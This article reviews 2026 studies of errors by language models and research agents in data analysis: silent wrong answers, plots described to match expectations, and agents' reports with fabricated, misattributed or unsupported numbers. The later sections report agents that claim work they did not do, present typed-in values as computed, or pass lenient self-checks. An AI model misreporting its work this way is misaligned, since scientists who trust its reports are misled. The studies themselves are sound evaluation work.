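*Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) examines the errors that remain when models write programs to analyze large files. Its benchmark, DataGovBench, uses 178 public datasets from government websites, which average about 210,000 rows and reach 11.9 million. Many of its 211 question sets have several parts. Gemini 2.5 Flash got every part right in 39.3% of the sets and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 38.9%, although both had software that fed error messages back to them and let them revise their programs. When each part was counted separately, they scored 50.2% and 53.4%.

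The benchmark is deliberately hard. Its developers removed questions on which programs by four different models all agreed, and text answers had to match the reference exactly. The causes of Gemini's wrong answers are therefore more useful than its score:

| Cause | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong filter | 32.4% |
| Failed conversion of dates, numbers or text | 23.2% |
| Wrong answer carried over from an earlier part | 8.7% |
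| Faulty chart | 6.8% |
| Wrong table | 4.3% |
| Misunderstood documentation | 3.9% |

Many filter errors came from conditions that the question didn't state. A population table may have rows for men, women and the total, and a program that adds all three counts everyone twice. Similarly, if the software writes a "mean" row after each run in a training log, a program that counts the rows will count the means too. Conversion errors included dates with the day first and numbers such as "1,234,567" that the program left as text.

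Showing Gemini more rows of each table did not improve its score. It scored 31.0% when it saw the first ten rows before writing its program, and 27.5% when it saw the column types and up to 200 rows. A short summary of each column, such as a list of its categories, raised the score to 36.0%. Describing the kinds of values in a column apparently helps a model write a correct program more than showing it many of those values.

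### Wrong results without a warning

A wrong filter or a failed conversion often produces a silent error. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) traced one such error through to a scientific result. They gave openly available models 20 data-preparation tasks from a long-running British study of young people. The models wrote and ran their programs in R, a statistical programming language.

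One of the weaker models, Ministral 3 14B, coded a set of missing incomes as "1" instead of "-1". The program ran without warnings and the new column looked normal. Nixon and colleagues then used the column to estimate how income at age 32 differed between people who had and had not been in paid work at 19. The estimate was −£38.64 with the correct data and +£10.60 with the model's data, so a researcher using the model's data would have reported the opposite relationship.

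The strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, fully completed only 75% of the tasks, yet its data gave exactly the right estimates in all six regressions that Nixon and colleagues ran. Some preparation errors don't change the final result. But a researcher can't tell which errors change it without comparing the data with a correct version, which normally doesn't exist.

Agents that review their own work also make silent errors. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its plan against its code and results. Running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DS-STAR attempted 1,054 data analysis tasks from three benchmarks and scored zero on 580. In 405 of those (69.8%), it gave a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting a problem. Of all the tasks it answered, 41.8% ended in a silent error. The true rate may be higher, because the audit did not count wrong answers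 that earned partial credit.

In one task, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. Its program paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other, which gave a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. In another task, a program joined two tables by year and dropped a year without any message.

### Checks while the program runs

Yan and colleagues built a system that tries to make silent errors visible. The model must submit each table operation in a fixed form that names the input tables and the settings. Software called the runtime compares these with what it has already recorded about the data. It can reject the operation and give the reason, or run it and attach a warning.

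One check concerns filters. Suppose the model wants the rows where the run is "b", but the example log uses capital letters. An ordinary program would return an empty table. The runtime rejects the filter if it has a complete list of the values in that column and "b" is not on it. More exactly, let *d* be the number of distinct values in the column, *L* the list of values the runtime has recorded and τ the longest list it will collect. It rejects a value *v* only if

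0 < *d* ≤ τ, *L* contains all *d* values, and *v* is not in *L*

The completeness condition prevents false alarms. If the runtime has read only the first four rows of the log, its list contains only A and B, but a filter for C may still be valid because C could appear in a later row.

Another check would have caught the 25-row table. When a program combines two tables that each have several rows, the runtime requires the program to specify either how the rows match or that every combination should be included. If a filter or a join returns no rows, the runtime reports the values involved and leaves the decision to the model, since an empty result can be correct.

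The scores below are all for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with and without these checks.

| | DS-STAR | New system, checks off | New system, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent errors in 1,054 tasks | 405 | 377 | 289 |
| KramaBench (mixed collections of files) | 48.4% | 64.6% | 72.3% |
| DA-Code (data preparation and analysis) | 46.4% | 50.6% | 52.9% |
| DABStep (financial data) | 32.9% | 42.2% | 52.4% |

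Human experts scored 76.8% on KramaBench. The new system also searches the files before the analysis and records the source of each piece of information. Without that search, silent errors rose to 409 even with the checks on, so the system needs both the search and the checks.

Even with everything switched on, 28.1% of the delivered answers were silently wrong. The checks worked best on faulty transformations, such as bad joins, which fell from 12.4% of delivered answers with DS-STAR to 3.7%. Errors in choosing the data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. This is expected from the design, because the runtime can compare an operation with the data but has no independent record of what the user meant. If a user asks about run C and the model filters for run A, the filter is valid and passes every check.

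### Tables that contain errors

The table itself can also be wrong, for example when a crashed run leaves an accuracy of 0.000 or someone enters 0.874 as 87.4. A careful analyst would exclude the first value and correct the second, but a program will average both with the rest unless the model writes code to handle them.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues separated finding such errors from dealing with them in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (October 2026). They took 154 flawed tables, each with a question, and had human reviewers identify the errors that could affect the answer. Three models (Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5 Mini) then answered each question from the original table, from a copy with the relevant errors marked, and from a copy the reviewers had repaired.

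Marking the errors changed accuracy only slightly, and the changes were statistically uncertain. When the models could run code, their accuracy was 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points higher with repaired tables than with tables whose errors were only marked.

When 87.4 is marked as wrong, the model still has to choose whether to replace it, and with what, or to drop the row. In the repaired tables, the reviewers had already made these decisions. The marking may also have created extra work, because it wrapped each wrong value in a text label, and a program can't average a column containing text until it has cleaned the column. The gap therefore probably overstates how badly models handle known errors, but it is so large that these differences are unlikely to explain all of it.

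The models also missed errors, and how often they did so depended on row order. Without code, GPT-5 Mini found all the flawed rows 43.9% of the time when they were near the top of the table and 60.6% of the time when they were near the bottom. With code, the effect was smaller but still present. A program's search for missing values doesn't depend on row order, but these models also had the whole table in their prompts and could judge it by reading.

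Zhang and colleagues made use of this weakness by having a model inspect five shuffled copies of a table and combining its five lists of suspected errors. They also gave the model detailed instructions for verifying each error and deciding what to do about it. On 313 tables, five models were 3.8 to 18.5 points more accurate with this method than with ordinary code execution, and the gain was statistically clear for four of them. The five extra inspections add to the computing cost of each analysis.

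### Finding planted patterns

A model that can run code can use logistic regression or any other standard method to find a pattern across many columns, instead of finding it by reading. It still has to decide what to look for. *SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well six leading models make that decision when they analyze tables of 1,000 rows with Python.

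The tables came from public datasets on subjects such as house prices and bike rentals. Jia and colleagues planted a pattern in each table so that a model could not answer from memory, and they used a separate program to confirm that the pattern was detectable. Some patterns were problems with the data, such as a few corrupted values or a category that really meant "unknown". Others were effects of one or two columns on the outcome. In a training log, for example, accuracy might rise with the learning rate up to a point and then fall.

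Effects that involve two columns can be hard to spot. Suppose accuracy is high when exactly one of two settings is above its median and low otherwise. Neither setting alone shows any relation to accuracy, so a program that examines one column at a time will miss the effect. A table with 30 columns has 435 pairs to check.

| Model | Data problems | Effects of columns | Effects, with prepared statistics |
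|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5% | 51.6% | 82.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5% | 45.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9% | 34.4% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2% | 29.7% | 65.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.6% | 18.8% | 53.1% |
| All six | 83.8% | 41.9% | 68.0% |

All six models were good at finding data problems, but they differed widely on questions about effects. With 64 of those questions per model, a difference of a few points could easily be chance, but the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 is far too large for that.

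GPT-5.6 Luna's analysis of a highway traffic table shows how a correct calculation can mislead. Luna was asked which two columns had the strongest joint effect on traffic. The correct answer was the month and the temperature, but Luna chose the month and the weather description after comparing several statistics, including mutual information, which measures how much some columns reveal about another. With 12 months and 28 descriptions, there are 336 possible combinations, with about three rows for each. Groups that small differ a lot by chance, which can make a pair of columns look informative when it isn't. Jia and colleagues suggest this may explain the mistake. A statistician would correct for it or use a different measure.

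The last column of the table shows the results when the models could also consult statistics prepared in advance, including correlations and the fitted effects of single columns and pairs of columns. The average score on effects rose by 26 points. These statistics suited the test unusually well because the method that produced them describes data in terms of single columns and pairs, exactly the kinds of effects that Jia and colleagues had planted. The gain might be smaller for a pattern that involves three columns or depends on the order of the rows.

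The wording of the question also mattered. Without the prepared statistics, the models identified 51.0% of effects when the question used technical terms and 32.8% when it used everyday business language. Some business questions were vague. One, "Which pairs of features behave unexpectedly when considered together?", was used for three different patterns, so some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable interpretations. Scientists ask vague questions too, and a model will often have to choose an interpretation or ask for clarification. The model has less to guess when the question names the outcome, the columns of interest and the kind of effect.

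### Choosing and interpreting a statistical test

Choosing the statistic is also the models' main weakness in *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026). This benchmark has 404 questions with definite answers, and 198 of them require the model to analyze a dataset. For these, the model picks one of 35 ready-made statistical functions instead of writing the calculation itself, then sets the options and interprets the output. GPT-5.1 answered 68.6% of all the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 66.3%.

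Zhu and colleagues examined 38 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong and Qwen2.5-72B got right. Statistical errors made up 74% of the mistakes. In one, the model searched for outliers when the question called for a test of whether two groups differ in spread. Another statistical error was misreading a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. The remaining 26% were engineering errors, such as a setting of the wrong type.

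This is a small sample of one older model's mistakes, and another result makes the cause of such mistakes less clear. When Zhu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 in a different agent framework, its score on the questions with datasets rose from 53.5% to 85.4%. The model's statistical knowledge was the same in both cases, so at least some of its "statistical" errors must have come from how the software organized the work. A researcher may be able to avoid those errors without waiting for a better model.

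Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, compared different kinds of scientific questions. They published their benchmark, SDABench, in July 2026. The models answered in text, apparently without code, so the scores don't measure code-based analysis. They do show which kinds of questions are hard. GPT-5.4, the best of the 15 models overall on open-ended questions about synthetic data, scored as follows:

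| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Describe the data | 94.8% |
| Test a claim about a wider population | 67.3% |
| Look for patterns that suggest a hypothesis | 53.8% |
| Estimate the effect of an intervention | 52.8% |
| Explain the mechanism behind a result | 47.0% |
| Predict new values | 34.5% |

For each wrong answer, Shi and colleagues recorded the first error, which could be in the scope of the question, the choice of variables, the method, the relationship between variables or the conclusion. Small models often chose the wrong variables. Stronger models did this less often, and their remaining errors were mostly in the method or the relationship between variables.

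Writing code would prevent some of the method errors, because they include cases where the model chose the right formula but applied it incorrectly. It would do little to stop the model from mistaking noise for a pattern or drawing a conclusion its own analysis doesn't support. In tasks that tested a claim about a wider population, unsupported conclusions occurred in 10.2% of the cases where they were possible. Claiming from the example log that longer training improves accuracy would be an unsupported conclusion.

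### Right once and right every time

A scientist usually runs an analysis once and needs that one answer to be right. A model's answers vary between attempts, even with the same file and question. The chance of at least one error grows with the number of attempts, just as it does with the number of cells in a column. If the attempts are independent, a model that is right 90% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being right five times in a row. To have a 90% chance of that, it would have to be right about 98% of the time.

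*Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes a test built around this idea, with 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, such as energy costs, weather records and financial models. Twenty-six models attempted each question five times with code execution in August 2026. The main score is the share of questions that a model answered correctly on all five attempts.

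| Model | Average over attempts | Right on all five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64% | 41% |

Claude Opus 5 was the most likely to be right on all five attempts, although GPT-5.5 had slightly higher average accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched Claude's average accuracy but was much less consistent.

Compounding a single success rate in this way doesn't describe these models well, because some questions are much harder than others. Gemini answered 41% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, 40% on some but not all, and 19% on none. If it had a 64% chance on every question, it would have answered only 11% correctly all five times and fewer than 1% incorrectly all five times.

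Repeating an analysis can reveal some errors, but not all. For the 40% of questions that Gemini got right only sometimes, five attempts would give at least two different answers, which would warn the user. For the 19% that it never got right, all five answers would be wrong, and they would look trustworthy if they agreed.

Newer models are more consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra leads the current leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, with 50 of the 80 questions (62.5%) right on all five attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Opus 5 in August. Inkling 2 Small has the highest average (71.3%) but is not in the top three on this measure.

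Artificial Analysis also classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models from the August test. In 57% of them, the model settled early on a wrong source or interpretation and kept to it. Running more code doesn't correct such a mistake if every later program starts from the same assumption. A fresh attempt in a new conversation is probably a better test than asking the model to check its work in the old one, because the model may start from a different interpretation.

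## Does the model report the data or what it expected to see?

A language model can misreport a result even when the program calculated it correctly. Suppose a lab compares training runs of 2,000 and 4,000 steps, and the program prints mean accuracies of 0.87 and 0.81, respectively. Longer training usually helps, so a language model might write that accuracy improved with more steps. Checking the program's code would not reveal this error.

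Reporting the expected result instead of the actual one does the most harm when a finding is surprising. If 95 of 100 results turn out as expected, an assistant that always reported the expected result would be right 95 times, so a test on ordinary tables would barely detect the problem. But the assistant would be wrong about the other five, which are the results most likely to teach the lab something.

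### Plots of altered data

Posit's *bluffbench* measures this problem with plots. Posit makes software for data analysis, including assistants that write code, run it and look at the resulting plots. In the hardest part of the test, the mocked condition, a hidden program alters a well-known dataset before the model plots it. One example uses mtcars, a small table of cars that comes with the programming language R. The program replaces each car's horsepower:

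new horsepower = highest horsepower in the table − true horsepower

*When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) describes a test using an altered version of the mtcars data, in which more powerful cars seem to get more miles per gallon instead of fewer. Each model is asked to "plot mpg vs hp in mtcars and tell me what you see", writes the plotting code and receives the resulting plot. In the replies quoted in the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described the usual decline in miles per gallon.

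The intuitive condition uses made-up data with suggestive names. One table lists weekly study hours and exam scores for 75 students. The scores don't depend on study time, except that students who study 20 to 25 hours score about 28 points higher. The baseline condition uses neutral names such as x and y, so the model has little reason to expect any particular pattern. Posit reported these scores for the same three models:

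| Condition | What the model plots | Scores, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mocked | Famous datasets, secretly altered | Under 10% |
| Intuitive | New data that contradict their column names | 50–65% |
| Baseline | New data with neutral names | 67–85% |

*bluffbench* uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade each reply against a written description of what an accurate reply would report. The mocked condition is the hardest, perhaps partly because models have memorized the famous datasets.

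### An accurate description that the model ignored

The error could arise when the model looks at the plot or afterwards, when it interprets what it saw. Altman and Couch (2026), in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, tried to separate the two. They first showed models the baseline plots as images, without having them write the code. Claude Opus 4.5 described 100% of the plots correctly, GPT-5.2 97% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 87%, so the models could read simple plots.

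For the plots that contradicted expectation, they added a second copy of the same model, which couldn't see the conversation and was told to ignore the axis labels. The main model received the copy's descriptions as text. These were fairly accurate, but the main model mostly doubted or ignored them, and its accuracy in the mocked condition did not improve. In one case, larger diamonds were cheaper in the data. The second copy described this correctly, but the main model still reported that price rose with size.

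Altman and Couch even placed the second copy's description inside the main model's own reply. Scores went up, but mostly because the grader credited the inserted text, which the main model still tended to ignore.

The error therefore seems to arise when the model combines the evidence with what it learned in training. When a second-hand description contradicts a famous dataset, there is some reason to doubt the description, but the model should report the conflict rather than present the familiar relationship as what the plot shows.

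Prompting Claude Opus 4.5 to write a note about the plot's visual features before interpreting them raised its accuracy to 92% in the intuitive condition, where the data were more realistic. The note did not help in the mocked condition.

### How the scores have changed

Newer models do much better. Each of these set a record in the mocked condition:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
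| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

The percentages fit 33 attempts per model (11 plots, three tries each), so 9% would be 3 correct replies and 73% would be 24. Claude Fable 5's score may be too low because, in nearly all of its failures, a safety filter had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

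Newer models' training data may also have included text about bluffbench, but a later experiment by Posit (2026) makes this less likely to explain the whole improvement. Posit asked models to alter a dataset, then showed them a plot of the original relationship without telling them it was the original. A model relying on its expectations could easily have described the effect of its own change, but the models reliably reported that the plot looked unaltered.

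Posit then built a harder test, bluffbench2, in which the plots contain small, realistic data faults. For example, one study site's missing cholesterol values might have been filled in with values that lie exactly on a straight line. A model gets full credit for mentioning the fault unprompted and half credit for mentioning it when asked what it sees. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%. Posit attributes these failures mainly to the models' vision, because models usually reported the same faults when the faults were slightly more obvious. Models were also less likely to notice a fault if they had added a fitted line to the plot, so it may help to ask for a plot of the raw points first.

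Posit sells a data-analysis assistant that works in small steps under a person's supervision, and these results support that design. Posit also reports that the assistant's prompting raised scores in the intuitive condition for most of the models it tried. Bluffbench is open source, so others can check the main results, but the assistant's prompting is not. The published scores do not cover the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

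### Data that contradict known biology

The conflict also occurs when agents analyze numbers with code. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells, along with the data files. For each question, they also prepared two edited versions of the files, one that lacked the evidence for the correct answer and one that supported a different answer. A reference calculation confirmed that each edit had the intended effect.

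Three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the data supported a different answer, they switched to it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Two GPT-5.6 models switched in 65% and 63% of runs.

Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with arbitrary codes in ten of the tasks. The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, but their accuracy with data hardly changed (94% to 91%). When the data were reversed, their answers matched the data in 93% of runs, up from 58%. The models could already do the analysis, but the familiar names seem to have kept them from reporting its result.

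A score based only on correct answers doesn't show this, so Zhang and Li also calculated "evidence-grounded accuracy". It counts a correct answer only if the agent also follows the data when they are reversed and, when the evidence is missing, changes its answer or says the question can't be answered from the data. By this measure, the Claude models' accuracy fell from 95% to 41%. Sonnet 5 answered every original question correctly but scored 31%, while Haiku 4.5 answered 87% correctly and scored 56%. With so few questions and agents, this change in ranking could be due to chance.

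The questions make the result harder to interpret. One was which gene "was used" to identify a type of cell in human tendon. That is about a published study, so an expert might reasonably keep the known answer even if one file contradicted it. But Zhang and Li point out that in most runs that kept the known answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed only 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types.

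### Explanations that contradict the agent's own table

An agent can also report its numbers correctly but explain them wrongly. *Position* (Eulig, 2026) had agents simulate a light detector buried in ice. The agents had to find out whether the light's arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons, two kinds of charged particle that produce light as they pass through the ice. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with Gemini models, the agent got a result that held up in the cases it presented but defended it with physics that its own data contradicted.

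In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash argued that electrons set off a shower of other particles, so their light should be more spread out in time than light from muons at every distance. These were its own measurements, in nanoseconds:

| Distance from the detector | Spread for muons | Spread for electrons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 4.73 | 5.68 |
| 20 m | 10.25 | 9.10 |
| 25 m | 8.84 | 6.61 |

The explanation fits only the first row.

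Eulig also gave five of the Claude agents a false background claim, that a larger share of the light from electrons arrives early. All five rejected it because their data showed the opposite. But one of them then justified its chosen measure by saying that muon light naturally spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. It had not checked this explanation against its own table, which listed 6.73 for muons and 6.52 for electrons at 10 meters.

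Eulig proposes testing an agent's explanation by using it to make a prediction for a setting that the agent did not use to support it. This test caught four of the seven cases. The other three involved a misleading measure, and exposing them required already knowing a better measure. Eulig designed these checks after classifying the runs, so the results don't show how well they would work on new cases. Eulig alone classified the runs, which cover a single physics problem. The runs show that the failure occurs, but not how often, and they don't establish that the wrong explanations came from the models' training.

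In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for similar failures on a larger scale. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in records of agents working on scientific problems, mostly in chemistry and materials science. In 68% of the records, an agent obtained a result and went on without using it. An agent revised a hypothesis because of contradicting evidence in only 26% of them.

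Both figures are hard to interpret. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, a task counted toward the 68% if the model ignored even one piece of evidence. Unused results were more common in routine workflows (82%) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%), and many routine results probably need no response. The 26% is a share of all records, including any in which no contradictory evidence came up. The models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) are also no longer current.

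### When doubt is reasonable

A good scientist doubts surprising data too. Before plotting mtcars, an analyst might give a 97% chance that powerful cars use more fuel and the data are sound, a 2% chance that a fault has reversed the relationship in the data, and a 1% chance that powerful cars really use less. If the plot shows that powerful cars use less, only the last two possibilities remain, and the chance of a fault rises to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.01), or about 67%. The analyst should suspect the data more than the theory, but it would still be wrong to report that the plot shows powerful cars using more fuel.

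*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that an unexpected observation may lower confidence in a theory, an experimental method or the source of the data, and that an AI system should revise its beliefs at the right level.

In a correct reply, the assistant would first report what the data show and point out that the result is unexpected. It should then test for a fault. In the altered mtcars table, looking up the lowest horsepower would reveal the fault, because the most powerful car now has a horsepower of 0. For the training runs at the start of this section, the assistant could check whether someone had swapped the step counts, whether all runs used the same test questions and whether the drop appeared with every seed. It should report any fault before changing the data or, if it finds none, report the drop along with the checks it made.

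One answer that Zhang and Li count as a failure comes close to this. They had moved the values of RHO, a gene normally active in the eye's rod cells, to the cone cells. Sonnet 5 found the gene far more active in cones, concluded that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods". It stated that this answer came from known biology and not from the RHO data. Its diagnosis was essentially right, and a scientist reading the explanation would have learned about the problem.

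Zhang and Li object that agents apply this doubt selectively. An assistant that looks for faults only in surprising results will remove errors that contradict its expectations and keep those that confirm them. It should therefore run the same basic checks on results that look normal.

Some developers build this behavior into their systems. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes an agent that searches for samples whose measurements differ sharply from those of similar materials, then proposes a cause that researchers can test. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) requires an agent to state how likely a hypothesis is before testing it and to link every later change in that estimate to a specific piece of evidence. Agents using this protocol reversed some of their initial beliefs in every task, in both directions. An agent that only planned its work never explicitly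 stated a belief and then updated it.

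## Do research agents report experiment logs and evaluation results correctly?

A research agent is a language model that uses tools to plan, run and report experiments over many steps. To write its report, it may have to pick a few dozen numbers out of thousands in its result files. Even if every program produced correct results, the agent can still report the wrong number, and the scientist who asked for the work often reads only the report.

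*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on each of 15 open research problems. The problems came from scientists, most of them at US national laboratories, who proposed follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. For each problem, the agent received the original paper with its code and data, and instructions on what the follow-up had to achieve and how the agent had to behave. For example, every number in the agent's paper had to trace to an entry in its logs. The agents had no time limit and submitted their code and logs with each paper.

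Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed the integrity check. None met all the conditions that the scientists had set.

### How one model judged 135 papers

A single language model, GPT-6 Astra, graded every submission four times. It worked as an agent that could open the submitted files, and it checked each submission against a list of criteria, such as whether the reported values trace to recorded outputs and whether the method in the paper matches the code. Claude Opus 5 had drafted the criteria and the scientists had corrected them. A criterion counted as met if GPT-6 Astra marked it as met in at least three of the four gradings, and a submission passed the check only if it met every criterion.

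Requiring a paper to meet every integrity criterion is strict, because each submission had about 18. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 18 criteria, only 15% of its papers would pass (0.9¹⁸). Claude Opus 5.5 met 90% of its criteria, and 4 of its 15 papers passed.

| Agent | Integrity criteria met | Papers that passed (of 15) | Papers with numbers that contradict the evidence |
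|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 14 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 14 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 11 |

If the pass mark had been 90% of the criteria instead of all of them, 31 submissions would have passed, all from the top three agents. The strict rule therefore explains some of those agents' failures, but every submission from the other six would still have failed under the lower mark.

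The most common problems were mismatches between the paper and its code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims of work the agent had not done (68). Only two submissions contained results that the agent had typed into its code and presented as computed.

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 submissions to see how such errors arose. In 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to confirm that every run had finished, but took the list of runs from the launch program instead of the original plan. The second program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent relied on this result in its later reviews.

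The judge's reliability is harder to establish. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-scoring agent. Its four gradings disagreed about whether a submission passed in only 11 of 135 cases, but it could have made the same mistake each time. Lee and colleagues found that it agreed with all 41 of the scientists' comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. But the scientists' questionnaire did not ask about integrity, so their answers can't confirm the 114 integrity failures.

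MLR-Bench (2025) gave agents research topics from machine learning workshops, and the coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the tasks. In the newer *Into the Unknown*, 84% of submissions failed the integrity check. Agents may have improved despite the similar figures, because a paper can fail the newer check for much smaller problems. Failing one criterion is enough, and the judge objected, for example, to a paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320.

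### Real numbers in the wrong place

Research agents can misreport results through fabrication or misattribution, though people often describe both as fabrication. In research on agents, fabrication means reporting a number that no experiment produced, while misattribution means reporting a real number as the result of the wrong experiment, metric or run. The two errors need different remedies, and a verdict of "failed" doesn't show which one occurred.

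Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, used the files from *Into the Unknown* to find out which is more common. They began by sorting the judge's decisions by type of criterion:

| What the judge checked | Share of these criteria that submissions failed |
|---|---|
| The paper matches the code | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to their source | 38% |
| The agent did the work it describes | 26% |
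| The agent reports baseline results honestly | 8% |
| The agent does not report results selectively | 5% |
| The code contains no typed-in results | 1% |

Submissions mostly failed where the judge compared the report with the work. They rarely failed the criteria aimed at outright cheating.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. For each number, an annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries from the agent's files, and could open other files.

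| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the right result | 158 |
| Present in the files, but from the wrong source | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |
| Not a result (a setting or an extraction error) | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values taken from the wrong source. The sample overrepresented numbers that a checking program had approved, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues reweighted it to represent all the numbers in the papers. After reweighting, 81% of unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong source.

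Some of the other six were quotations from earlier literature, and others seemed to be quantities that the agent calculated while writing and never saved. An agent may also have invented some of them, but it's impossible to tell from the files alone.

Agents misattributed numbers in several ways. One reported a standard deviation, which measures scatter, as an average error. Another reported the baseline's score as the score of its own proposed method. A third reported that a quantum circuit grew by a factor of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in its files was a running time in seconds.

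The labels are good but not perfect. Two annotators agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labeled, after one had revised four labels to fit the written rules. When the first annotator relabeled 20 numbers without seeing the original labels, 75% of the labels stayed the same, and every change was toward "wrong source". Both annotators belonged to the research team. The share of misattributed numbers could differ in other fields, since all 18 submissions come from one benchmark.

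People also publish papers with wrong numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research on statcheck, a program that recalculates published p-values in psychology from the test statistics printed beside them. It found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Statcheck detects only one kind of error, so this rate can't be compared directly with the agents' error rates.

### One seed reported as the mean

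Another form of misattribution is to report the result of a single seed as the average over several. In the example log, run B has an accuracy of 0.886 with seed 1 and 0.849 with seed 2. Suppose an agent fills in a table of mean accuracies and copies the first value for B:

| Run | Correct mean | Mean in the agent's table |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8695 | 0.870 |
| B | 0.8675 | 0.886 |
| C | 0.8730 | 0.873 |
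| D | 0.8690 | 0.869 |

The agent did train run B and measure 0.886, but B moves from last place to first, so a scientist who reads only the table will choose the wrong run.

Checking the report by searching the agent's files for each number would do more harm than good in this case. The search would accept 0.886 because it appears in the log, but would reject 0.873, the correct mean for run C, if the agent hadn't saved its averages.

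Searching did almost as badly on the real papers. It accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one of the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled, and 95% in the other. They also searched for numbers they had deliberately made wrong by shifting the last digits, and found 88% of them somewhere in the files.

Chance alone can produce matches at this rate. An accuracy written to three decimals has only 1,000 possible values from 0 to 0.999. If a set of files contains 2,000 results spread at random over that range, any accuracy an agent writes has about an 86% chance of matching at least one of them (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). A useful check has to establish a number's provenance, which is the record of the data and computation that produced it.

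### A checker that looks for the source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that does this without using a language model. It takes five steps:

1. It extracts every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent from the paper, if the number has at least two significant digits. It also stores the number's context. In a sentence, this is the surrounding text, and in a table it is the row label, the column header and the caption.
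2. It collects all the values in the agent's result files, along with their labels, such as the column header and the first fields of the row. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it. It also ignores bulk data such as long arrays.
3. It finds the values that round to the reported number. For example, 0.87487 in a file matches 0.8749 in the paper.
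4. It scores how well the words around the number fit the label of each matching value.
5. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are the same number with the last digits changed slightly. The real number must score higher than every decoy.

If *C* is the set of words in the number's context and *E* the set of words in the label, the score in step 4 is

*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| · |*C*|)

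The numerator counts the words that the two sets share, and the denominator keeps labels from scoring well just because they are long. The program certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of all the decoys.

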